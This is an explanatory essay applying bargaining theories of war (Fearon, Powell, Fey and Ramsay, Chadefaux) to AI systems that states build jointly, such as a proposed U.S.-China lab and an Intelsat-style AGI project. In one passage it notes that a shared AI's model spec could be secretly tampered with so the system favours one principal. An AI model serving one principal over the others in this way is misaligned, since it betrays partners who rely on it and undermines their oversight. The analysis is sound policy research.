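# Uncertainty about who a jointly built AI will empower, and whether it helps or harms agreement

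## What is a shared AI, and how could it make one of its owners stronger than the others?

A shared AI is a single AI system that two or more parties, such as states or companies, build and direct together under an agreement. Each party is a principal, meaning that the AI acts on its behalf and should serve its interests. Governments have jointly owned expensive technology before, including communications satellites. But an advanced AI may make one partner much stronger than the rest, and the partners may have no idea which one when they sign the agreement.

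*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes this situation formally. Two or more principals consider building an agent that will act for all of them, and each wants to know how much weight its own interests will get relative to the others'. Most other writing on AI and the balance of power deals with races, in which rivals build separate systems and try to finish first. Findings about races do not automatically apply to a shared AI, because partners in one project see more of each other's work and jointly own something they could lose.

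### Proposals for joint development

The boldest proposal, made by Goldstein and Salib (2025) in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, is to merge a top American laboratory with a top Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a venture they nickname OpenSeek. Because a model is code and costs almost nothing to copy, the leading country could let the other catch up at once by sharing its model. A promise to do so would not be credible, because a country could secretly train a better model and share an inferior one. If the joint laboratory is the best in the world, however, each country knows that it is at the frontier when it uses the laboratory's products. They argue that it would be harder to persuade countries to accept disarmament than it was with nuclear weapons, because a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up its medical, scientific and commercial uses.

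OpenSeek would train one base model and then adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power that runs a finished model, roughly equally, since a country with 10,000 times less of it could run 10,000 times fewer copies. The plan is meant to give both countries the technology while preserving the current balance of power. It works only as long as OpenSeek stays ahead of every other laboratory, including any that either government runs secretly. Goldstein and Salib count on high pay, pooled talent and government money to keep it ahead.

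Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out a more detailed plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the supply of chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join, but not as a founder. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to own a global satellite network. Forethought's earlier *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project and CERN, because AGI will serve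 mainly commercial purposes.

Under this plan, the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The other founders would together hold 15 percent of the votes, so to reach two thirds the United States would need nearly all of their votes or some from non-founders.

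Actual diplomacy is far from either design. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). By November the agenda included exchanging testing methods, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported, and both countries were still competing for the lead.

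### Where an advantage could come from

Even if two countries build one AI system together and receive the same model and computing power, each country's gains still depend on how well it can use what the system produces. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note an argument from sceptics of rapid growth that even the most brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change an economy. In a shared project, the same constraints would also make the gains uneven, because a country with more factories or faster procurement would turn the same designs into more goods or weapons.

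Staff also carry home what they learn. Goldstein and Salib welcome this, since leaks help both rivals when they need to advance together. But one side may learn more than the other. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and the side that starts behind would have more to learn in a joint laboratory. Designers could limit what the members share. Intelsat's members shared all technical information, but an online commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggested that an AGI project might share only some, with each founder holding an encrypted piece of the weights.

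A shared AI's hardware also has to be located in some country. Forethought's 2026 plan puts half of the project's data centres in the United States, partly to make the deal attractive to Washington. The plan acknowledges that the United States could seize full control of the data centres once AGI exists, and it includes two safeguards. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches, and, if the technique proves feasible, nobody could decrypt the weights without the agreement of two thirds of the founders. However, a kill switch could only stop a partner from using a system it had seized, without restoring the other partners' access.

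Finally, the system itself could come to serve one principal more than the others. Somebody has to write and revise its "model spec", the document that sets out how it should behave. Forethought's draft treaty treats constraints on that document, such as a rule against loyalty to any single country or person, as a major decision. Secret tampering could make the system favour one principal, but Critch and Russell found that this can also happen without tampering. When principals hold different beliefs about the world, an arrangement that can't be improved for one without making another worse off will generally give more priority over time to the principal whose beliefs better predicted what the AI observes. The principals sign willingly because each expects to be proved right.

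These gains matter for bargaining to the extent that they outlast the agreement. A principal that leaves may lose access to the model at once, but it keeps whatever it has already built with the model, the know-how of its staff, and any data centre it hosts. A power shift is a change over time in what each party could get if the agreement ended, so a principal can profit greatly from a shared AI without any power shift if it would lose that profit by leaving. The most extreme shift would give one party a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all others and keep doing so.

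### The bargaining range, and why breakdown is a puzzle

Breakdown occurs when the parties fail to reach an agreement, or end one by walking out, sabotage or force, even though a deal better for all of them existed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence in which states respond to any rival's bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. They are writing about races, but a partner who feared that a joint project was coming to serve someone else's interests would have a similar motive, and probably better access.

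All of these ways out involve some loss, which is why they are hard to explain. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two states that both know a war would bring losses don't avoid them by agreeing beforehand on a division that reflects their strength.

His example has two parties dividing $100. Either can fight instead of settling. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so its expected value to each is $50 minus $20, or $30. Neither will accept less than $30 in a settlement, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that to a fight. In whole dollars, these splits range from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that every party prefers to breakdown. The surplus is what remains after each party has received as much as breakdown is worth to it. Here it is $40, which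 is the total the two would lose by fighting.

Suppose the stake is worth 1, party A would win a fight against party B with probability p, and fighting would cost them c_A and c_B respectively. If neither minds risk, A will accept any share above p − c_A, and B will agree to give A any share below p + c_B. The range of shares both would accept is c_A + c_B wide, whatever p is.

If A grows strong enough to win three fights in four, fighting is worth $55 to A and $5 to B. Both then prefer a deal to a fight if A gets between $55 and $95. This range is as wide as before, but it no longer includes an even split. Since deals that both prefer still exist, an uneven gain in strength does not by itself explain why bargaining would break down.

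Fearon needed three assumptions: there is some true probability of victory and both sides know that there is, neither side likes to gamble for its own sake, and the parties can divide the stake finely. The last looks shaky for a single AI system, which is less like a pile of money than like a throne. But the proposals above do divide it, into compute, equity and votes, and Fearon pointed out that side payments, turn-taking or even lotteries can split things that seem indivisible. (Mafia families, he noted, have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.)

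Fearon's argument extends to a shared AI if a split takes the place of war, leaving each principal with whatever it can get on its own. A split means duplicating a laboratory, losing access and perhaps facing a hostile former partner. If it destroys value, rational partners should be able to find an agreement they all prefer. Fearon gives two main reasons they might not: private information, which a party has reason to misrepresent, and the commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself to terms it will later want to break.

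### Three kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertainty about who will gain" can describe quite different situations.

Private information is something one party knows about its own strength or resolve that the others do not. For example, a government entering a joint project might know that its army already runs a powerful model in secret. The other parties are uncertain about a present fact, and the government could end that uncertainty right away if it were willing to reveal the truth and able to prove it.

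Under shared ignorance, all parties hold the same uncertain beliefs about who will gain, and none knows more than the others. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China agree that each has a 50 percent chance of a decisive strategic advantage. Ignorance would still be shared if both governments put the American chance at 80 percent, because neither would have private information or know how things will turn out. The paper loosely compares this position to a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose terms without knowing which place they will occupy.

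Open disagreement also concerns the future, but here the parties' forecasts differ and everyone knows it. For example, American officials might expect the shared AI to favour America while Chinese officials expect it to favour China, and neither side changes its mind after hearing the other's view. Critch and Russell assume this kind of disagreement, in which each principal knows what the others believe and no longer wishes to revise its own view. Fearon was warier of it. Following the economist John Harsanyi, he held that fully rational people with the same information should arrive at the same probabilities, so a difference that does not come from private information must come from bias or from the limits of human reasoning about a complicated world.

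Those limits may matter a good deal with AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong, so different parties will probably reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. They are writing about rival systems, but a joint system would also be hard to measure. Disagreement alone can also eliminate the bargaining range. If both parties in Fearon's example feel certain of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much.

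### Signing, learning and leaving

The effect of any of this depends on when the principals learn who gains. They settle the terms at signing and learn who gains later, perhaps in a single week, perhaps over years of ambiguous signs. Each principal also has a last chance to leave, after which it either can't leave or would achieve nothing by leaving.

Law partly determines that last deadline. Finke, who studies treaties to limit AI rather than to build it, recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. That is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally bars a state from withdrawing on its own, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state may cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but only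 one that the parties did not foresee. Principals who signed knowing that the AI would favour one of them could hardly make that claim. Forethought's draft treaty sets a deadline for reopening its terms, because it is an interim arrangement and a definitive one is due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

The deadline also depends on how long a loser could still stop the winner by force. Goldstein and Salib warn that in a race, a country that has fallen behind may see a preventive attack as its last hope of stopping the leader. In a shared project, working kill switches would give a founder that had lost ground more time to act, because it could still halt the data centres. It would lose that ability for good once another founder had a decisive strategic advantage. After that the loser could not undo the agreement, so winner and loser can both reconsider while they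 are still able to act only if they learn who gains beforehand.

Is an agreement on a shared AI easier to reach and keep when none of the parties knows who will gain from the AI? And do better forecasts of those gains make the agreement more likely to break down?

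## How does hidden information make bargains fail?

Fearon treated war as a failed bargain, which is now the standard approach. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how this approach replaced explanations based on the pursuit of victory.

Fearon's first explanation for such failures starts with private information, which is not enough on its own to cause them. Suppose two governments each know things about their own army that the other doesn't. Each should realise that its estimate of who would win leaves out whatever the other knows. If they pooled their knowledge, they would agree on an estimate, and there would always be some deals that both preferred to fighting. So Fearon asked what stops them from telling each other what they know.

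He answers that each government wants to avoid a fight but also wants good terms. It has a reason to exaggerate its strength or willingness to fight, because doing so may win concessions. Sometimes it has a reason to hide its strength instead, because an opponent who knew its plans could prepare for them. It may also hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

Fearon was writing about war, but a principal bargaining over a shared AI would have similar motives. It would want its partners to believe it could manage well without them. If it had a secret laboratory, it would probably not tell them, since they might insist on inspecting or closing it.

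### Cheap words and costly signals

In Fearon's model, one state decides how much to demand from a rival without knowing how strong the rival is or how badly a war would hurt it. The rival can first announce what it would fight over. If the first state demanded less after hearing a tough announcement, every rival would make one, however weak it was, and the announcement would reveal nothing. Fearon proved that, if the first state does not choose its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever the rival says, and the risk of war is the same as if the rival had kept silent. He allowed an exception for parties that deal with each other often enough to build a reputation, which may matter more for partners in a long AI project than for two states in a single crisis.

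His main illustration is July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight. Three days earlier their foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was hiding his government's support for Austria's plan to crush Serbia. He didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war. Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Grey, may not have realised until 29 July that he needed to warn Germany more strongly. By then Austria and Germany would have found it much harder to back down.

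A signal is informative only if a weaker or less determined state would hesitate to send it. Mobilising troops can meet this test, and so can a public threat that would embarrass a leader at home if it proved empty. But bluffers often hesitate to send such signals because they fear war, so a determined state may run a real risk of a war that neither side wants in order to show its determination. Leaders in 1914 also believed that striking first brought a large advantage, which narrowed the range of deals they could rely on. Fearon thought that relatively few such signals were then enough to commit both sides to war.

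A principal in a joint AI project could build its own data centre to show that it is able to leave, which would be more convincing than just saying so. But the data centre would also make it easier to leave, and the other principals might start preparing to leave as well.

### A safe offer and a greedy one

Fearon's example of two parties dividing $100 can show how hidden strength leads to a fight. Suppose one party, the proposer, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The other party, the responder, is either strong, with a 75% chance of winning a fight, or weak, with a 25% chance. Only the responder knows which it is. Fighting still costs each of them $20, so a fight is worth $55 to a strong responder and $5 to a weak one. The responder accepts any offer that gives it at least as much as a fight would.

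The proposer's best offer is either $55, which both kinds of responder will accept, or $5, which only a weak responder will accept.

| Offer to the responder | Proposer gets, if the responder is weak | Proposer gets, if the responder is strong |
|---|---|---|
| $55 (safe) | $45 | $45 |
| $5 (greedy) | $95 | $5, after a fight |

If the responder is equally likely to be strong or weak, the greedy offer earns the proposer $50 on average, while the safe offer earns a certain $45. The proposer therefore makes the greedy offer, which leads to a fight half the time. A strong responder would like to get $55 by announcing its strength, but the announcement isn't credible because a weak responder would say the same thing.

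Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), give the general rule for this kind of model. Let p_s and p_w be the chances that a strong and a weak responder would win, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs of fighting as shares of the prize. The greedy offer pays when the proposer's estimate of the chance that the responder is strong falls below

(p_s − p_w) / (p_s − p_w + c_A + c_B).

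With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.5/0.9, or about 56 percent. If fighting cost each side only $10, the threshold would rise to about 71 percent, so proposers gamble more readily when fighting costs less. If principals who fail to agree split up instead of fighting, those who would lose a lot from a split should be more careful about making greedy demands on one another.

In Fearon's version of the model, the proposer knows exactly how likely each side is to win and is unsure only about the responder's cost of fighting, but faces the same trade-off. This version contradicts the historian Geoffrey Blainey's claim that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Two principals could likewise agree completely about how each would do alone and still break up because one misjudged how much the other would mind a split.

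### Japan and Russia in 1904

Fearon used the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to show how hidden information about strength can make bargains fail. Russian leaders were almost certain of beating Japan. At the imperial council that decided on war, on 4 February, Japan's chief of staff put its chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If "almost certain" means 95 percent, the two estimates add up to 145 percent, when the true chances can only add up to 100. The bargaining range disappears once the excess over 100 percent is larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, measured as a share of the value of what they are fighting over.

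In 1903, Russia and Japan exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria. Japan repeatedly offered compromises. The Tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, but they made no real concessions because they expected Japan, as the weaker power, to settle for less.

Fearon attributed much of the disagreement to things that only the Japanese knew. Their intelligence service had given them a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region, and they understood better than any European power how much a decade of reform and training had improved their largely untested army. They could not use this knowledge in the negotiations, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe boasts about the army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

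It is less certain how well the case supports the theory. Most European observers shared Russia's confidence, which may have come as much from prejudice as from missing information. Britain, Japan's recent ally, was the main exception, and it knew more about Japan's forces, which fits Fearon's reading better. But Fearon had doubts about the wider pattern. When an opponent refuses to back down, rational leaders should conclude that it may be stronger than they thought and that they are less likely to win. Fearon knew of no clear example of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggested that the limits of human reasoning might explain disagreements about strength better than military secrets do.

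### Can both sides be optimistic and rational?

Mutual optimism is the idea that wars happen because both sides expect to do well. Fey and Ramsay argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that it cannot explain a war between rational opponents, and they introduced their argument with a game of dice.

Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree, they bet on who rolled higher, and each pays a small fee. If Bob bets only when his roll is above average, on a 4, 5 or 6, Alice can't win with a 4, so she should bet only on a 5 or 6. Bob can work this out too, which makes a 5 a bad bet for him. In the end each would bet only on a 6, which could only produce a tie, and neither wants to pay a fee for a tie, so they never bet, whatever they roll.

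Fey and Ramsay proved a similar result for war. It holds if war requires both sides to stand firm, either side can choose to settle instead, and the terms of the settlement don't depend on who chose it. Each side can then infer from the other's willingness to fight that the other has good reasons for confidence, and at least one of them should prefer to settle. Fey and Ramsay did not count the greedy offer as mutual optimism. Once the responder has refused $5, the proposer knows that the responder is strong and would gladly offer $55. Only the rule that a refusal means war prevents this, and two governments with a telephone hotline could get around it.

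Slantchev and Tarar replied that, in this proof, one side can impose peace on an opponent that would do better by fighting. In one of their examples, a state could get a quarter of the prize by fighting but has to accept a settlement that gives it only a fifth, because the other side can always choose the settlement. Someone can turn down a bad bet, but a country facing an attack has to offer something to avoid it. If a hotline could always postpone war, a state satisfied with the status quo would never need to concede anything. Slantchev and Tarar also showed that when the responder might be weak, middling or strong, a proposer can remain hopeful after a refusal and make another offer that is too low.

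Slantchev and Tarar concluded that mutual optimism causes war through gambles like the greedy offer. In their model, war breaks out exactly when the proposer thinks the responder is probably weak and the responder is in fact strong. Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, objected that this is nearly true by definition, because Slantchev and Tarar call a proposer optimistic at the point where the greedy offer becomes worth making. Fey and Ramsay also pointed out the awkward consequence that, among proposers who gamble, those who are more confident start fewer wars, provided that their confidence is justified. If the responder has a 50 percent chance of being strong, the greedy offer fails half the time, but if the chance is 10 percent, it fails one time in ten.

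A principal can usually leave a shared AI project without its partners' consent, so the 2007 proof, which assumes that breakdown needs everyone's consent, is a poor fit. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) examines the case in which either side can start a war alone, and finds that war is possible even when both sides are pessimistic.

In one of their examples, each of two countries has a one in three chance of having a hidden weakness. Two countries without the weakness are evenly matched, but a country without it beats a weak one 65 percent of the time. A settlement gives each country half of the prize. Suppose that each country loses the equivalent of a tenth of the prize if they fight. A country without the weakness wins 55 percent of the time on average, so fighting is worth 45 percent of the prize to it, which is less than the settlement. A weak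 country would do even worse. But suppose each country expects any opponent without the weakness to attack. War with such an opponent would then happen either way, so a country's own decision matters only if its opponent is weak. For a country without the weakness, attacking a weak opponent is worth 55 percent of the prize, which is more than the settlement. If neither country has the weakness, both therefore attack, and the war leaves both worse off than the settlement. The game also has a peaceful outcome, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects of the other. Partners in an AI project might abandon it in much the same way, each leaving because it expects any partner that can manage alone to leave.

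The debate continues with *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024), which shows that two rational countries can each see a path to victory when they are uncertain about both capability and resolve. The stronger country hopes that its enemy will collapse in the first battle, while the weaker one hopes to survive that battle and then outlast an enemy that tires of fighting. Debs applies this to the war between Japan and the United States from 1941 to 1945. Even Fey and Ramsay accept that private information can lead to war, but they dispute whether optimism on both sides is the reason.

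### The ambiguous years before advanced AI

The political scientist Sarah Kreps applies similar reasoning to rivals building separate AI systems in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection of papers published by the research institute RAND. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when nobody can tell how far the others have got because progress is hidden in datasets, private code and computing clusters. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

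She concludes that fast, visible progress would be safer than slow, secret progress, because rivals who could follow each other's work would be less likely to misjudge it. AGI might then help by simulating the effects of a blockade or sanctions, giving governments similar forecasts.

Kreps explicitly assumes a moderate level of transparency, in which governments and competing companies can see signs of capability, such as test results and the scale of training runs, even if designs and training data stay secret. Most of the argument depends on this assumption, because rivals who can already observe each other's progress have largely overcome the problem Fearon identified, that parties have reasons to hide or distort what they know. The speed of AI development does not by itself make that progress visible.

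Kreps acknowledges that rivals might refuse to be open, because a country that reveals its progress may lose out if the other doesn't do the same. She notes that China might see secrecy as an advantage. She answers that countries can open up in small steps that others can verify, and that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake. She also considers the risk that AI systems will make errors or reinforce their users' false assumptions, and so cause the crises they are supposed to prevent. She recommends that armed forces test the systems early and agree on what to do when they fail. Outsiders could check development through audits of hardware and records of computing and energy use.

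Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, argues in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, but Brundage expects computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. A shorter wait would mean fewer years of ambiguity, but also less time to introduce transparency gradually.

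A shared AI would provide some of this transparency automatically, since partners who run one project can see the same test results and training runs. They would know less about what each could do outside the project. One partner might have a second laboratory or a stolen copy of the weights, or its government might mind a split less than it pretends. A partner who didn't know this could offer the other too little, like someone who offers $5 to a person who would refuse it.

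### When nobody has anything to hide

If no principal knows more than the others about whom the AI will empower, none can gain by bluffing about its own prospects, and none has a secret about them to protect. Private information about those prospects therefore can't make the bargain fail.

Suppose that in the $100 example the responder is again equally likely to be strong or weak, but now neither side knows which. The responder has an even chance of winning a fight, so a fight is worth $30 to it. The proposer offers $30, the responder accepts, and the proposer keeps $70. When the responder knew its own strength, half of the proposer's offers ended in a fight, and the proposer made only $50 on average. The responder averages $30 in both cases, so the proposer's extra $20 is the average amount the two sides previously lost by fighting. If the responder secretly learns its strength before it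 answers, it rejects the $30 offer whenever it turns out to be strong.

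## How does a known future gain in power make bargains fail?

In the $100 example, the parties bargain only once. Parties that will go on bargaining can fight if both know that one is about to become stronger, even when neither has a secret. This is the usual form of Fearon's second explanation for war, the commitment problem.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that hidden information gives a strange account of some wars. Britain made larger and larger concessions to Germany while it was unsure of Hitler's aims, and stood firm once it was surer of them. That does not fit the hidden-information account, in which Britain fought in 1939 because it misjudged what Hitler wanted and offered him too little. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east. Long civil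 wars are also hard to explain by hidden information, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows the other's strength and determination quite well.

### Fearon's model of preventive war

Suppose two parties divide a prize worth 1 every year, forever. Each year A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or fights. If they fight, B loses a one-time amount c, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on. A's chance of winning is p1 this year and a higher p2 in every later year, and both parties know this. Each values next year's prize at d times this year's, where d is less than 1, so the whole stream of prizes is worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d).

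If B fights now, it can expect

(1 − p1)/(1 − d) − c.

If B waits, a fight next year will be worth only (1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c. A makes every offer, so from next year it will leave B with exactly that much and keep the rest. A can try to make up for this in advance, but the most it can give B this year is the whole of this year's prize, which is 1. By waiting, then, B can get at most

1 + d × [(1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c].

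B attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − d and cancelling what they have in common leaves

d·p2 − p1 > c(1 − d)².

Let d be 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10, and let c be 3 and p1 be 0.5. The right-hand side is then 3 × 0.01, or 0.03. B therefore attacks if 0.9 × p2 is more than 0.53, which requires A's chance of winning to rise by about nine percentage points, from 0.5 to just above 0.589.

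| A's chance of winning from next year | B's yearly share from next year | Most B can get by waiting | B's value for fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| 55% | 15% | 2.35 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 10% | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 65% | 5% | 1.45 | 2.00 |

If fighting costs A 3 as well, each side can expect 2 from a fight, while a permanent even split would give each of them 5. A would gladly promise that split to avoid being attacked. But if A's chance of winning then rose to 65 percent, A could demand 95 percent of the prize, and B would give in, because a fight would then be worth no more to B than the remaining 5 percent. B can foresee this, so B can't rely on A's promise.

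### Fearing the later peace

A and B agree about each side's chance of winning a fight this year and next year, and they fight partly because they agree. If B wrongly believed that A's chance of winning would stay at 50 percent, it would accept 20 percent of the prize this year and, after discovering its mistake, 5 percent from then on. B would do much worse than by fighting, but there would be no war. Real governments have to estimate future shifts in power, and *Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that models that leave this out predict too many wars.

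Fearon stresses that B, the declining state, fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, rather than a later attack by A. His example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough of the oil the United States relied on to have great leverage over it. Fewer competing sellers would predictably have meant higher prices, whatever Saddam Hussein intended.

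For the same reason, reassurance about motives doesn't solve the problem. A friendly partner in a shared AI might still ask for better terms after the AI had made that partner stronger, as companies and governments routinely do when their position improves.

In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, it could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans, which Austrian leaders thought might break up their empire. Russia could have promised restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Still, German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so he concludes that fear of Russia's growth did not cause the First World War by itself, but made them more willing to risk war. The historian A.J.P. Taylor held that every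 war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, while the political scientist Jack Levy argues that preventive motives are rarely enough on their own to cause war.

### How fast power can move

Powell turned Fearon's result into a general condition. Let V be the value of everything the parties have to divide from now on, and let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be what each could secure for itself at time t by ending the agreement. A is about to gain. To keep B from fighting, A can hand over everything available in the current period and promise B a share of what comes later. But A can't credibly promise to keep less than it could take by force at that point, which is M_A(t+1). If the most A can credibly offer is less than M_B(t), B fights. Rearranged, the condition for breakdown is

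d·M_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

The left-hand side measures how much A's power grows in one period, and the right-hand side is the surplus. Bargaining breaks down when A's power grows by more than the surplus can offset.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. In the example, a jump in A's chance of winning from 50 to 65 percent in one year leads to war. If the chance instead rises by five points a year for three years, the two sides can avoid war. A gives B 65 percent of the prize in the first year, 60 percent in the second and 55 percent in the third, then takes 95 percent from then on. B ends up just as weak as in the one-year case, but the slower shift gives A time to compensate B for its loss of power.

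The outcome also depends on who makes the offers. With A's cost of fighting set at 3, the surplus in the example is 6, and a rise to 65 percent is far too small to meet Powell's condition. War still occurs in Fearon's model because A, once it is stronger, sets the terms and takes the whole surplus on top of what it could win by force. In Powell's version, the declining party makes the offers, and with the same numbers B would never attack, even if A were certain to win from next year on. So a shift that meets Powell's condition breaks the agreement whatever the bargaining procedure, while a much smaller one can break it if the party that gains power also sets the terms. Partners in a shared AI could require everyone's consent to new terms, but this would help only as long as the stronger partner kept respecting the rule.

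Powell finds the same mechanism where striking first brings an advantage. A party that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike, which shifts power toward the opponent. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize and the parties are patient, no peaceful division is stable once a party's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks than when the other side does. A government that hosts a joint project's data centres might be tempted to seize them by surprise, since negotiating would give its partners time to shut them down.

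Sometimes the thing being divided also makes whoever holds it stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. A powerful AI system would be similar, since each improved version would be both a benefit to share and a means of getting more. In a later model, Fearon found that parties can bargain peacefully over such things if each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The weaker side then concedes a little at a time. War becomes possible if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. In that model a jump of any size can lead to war if the parties are patient, but Powell traces this to the assumption that war causes a one-off loss, which becomes trivial next to a prize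 that lasts for ever. If fighting instead destroys a fixed share of the prize, only a fairly large jump leads to war.

Powell sees prizes that can't be divided as another commitment problem, not a separate cause of war. For example, two governments could use a lottery, as Fearon suggests, to decide who controls an AI, but the loser could still try to take it.

The shift in power may even happen inside one of the parties. A leader may reject a settlement that is good for the country if accepting it would make the leader more likely to lose office, because domestic rivals can't credibly promise to share the benefits after they take over. A government might leave a shared AI project for this reason even though the country as a whole would gain by staying.

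### Giving strength away

Fearon noticed that a party about to gain power may have reason to give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength, because this could save it from attack. He read the old European practice of "compensation" this way. When one state gained territory, it was supposed to let the others gain some too. The practice could be brutal to outsiders. Russia's victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria, and the powers restored the balance in 1772 by taking land from Poland.

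In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) proved a version of Fearon's remark. In his model, two states bargain over both a territory and the resources that decide who would win a war. If they have no secrets from each other and can trade these resources freely, they never fight, however large the coming shift in power. In the example above, A could avoid an attack by giving up enough strength to keep its later chance of winning below 58.9 percent.

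Chadefaux offers the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example. The United States had announced that it would build a navy "second to none", and Britain could see that its own would soon fall behind. The treaty limited the navies of five countries, and carrying it out meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. It is hard to know whether the treaty prevented a war. He argues that preventive and pre-emptive wars are rare partly because states avoid growing in ways that would provoke one. That may well be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any war that didn't happen can be counted as evidence for it.

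The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, is closer to a shared AI. It put French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, which could monitor production and impose fines but could not physically enforce its decisions. Chadefaux thinks monitoring was valuable anyway, because a country that kept breaking such precise rules would give its neighbours early warning. Unlike the Treaty of Versailles, the arrangement did not hold back Germany's economy. It also had commercial purposes, so the security bargain was not the only reason it survived.

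This solution works only if a party can hand over some of its strength. Knowledge, training and experience are hard to give back. Chadefaux answers that they count mainly in combination with material resources, so a party can offset an advantage in knowledge by giving up material. For instance, a partner whose engineers had learned more from a joint AI might accept fewer chips, as long as chips still limited what it could do. Other capabilities can't be divided. A state about to acquire its first nuclear weapon can't give up half of it, and may have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that it becomes the vulnerable party. A decisive strategic advantage could pose the same problem.

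Chadefaux also shows that war can return when the same resource provides both wealth and military strength and the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side. The declining side needs large concessions now to make up for its later weakness, but the rising side would rather keep the benefits. He suggests that China, for example, might not be willing to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours.

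### When the gain is a choice

In Fearon's model, A's power grows by itself, as it might through economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which governments choose to make. They find that if a rival can see the decision perfectly, peace prevails because the threat of preventive war deters the investment.

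Using the earlier numbers, suppose that A's chance of winning stays at 50 percent unless A builds a weapon that will raise it to 65 percent next year. Without the weapon, A can take 80 percent of the prize each year, which is worth 8. If A starts building the weapon where B can see it, B attacks and A's expected payoff is only 2. A therefore doesn't build, and B has no reason to attack. In Fearon's model, the forecast that A will grow stronger would have caused a war, but here it prevents one because A can choose not to grow stronger.

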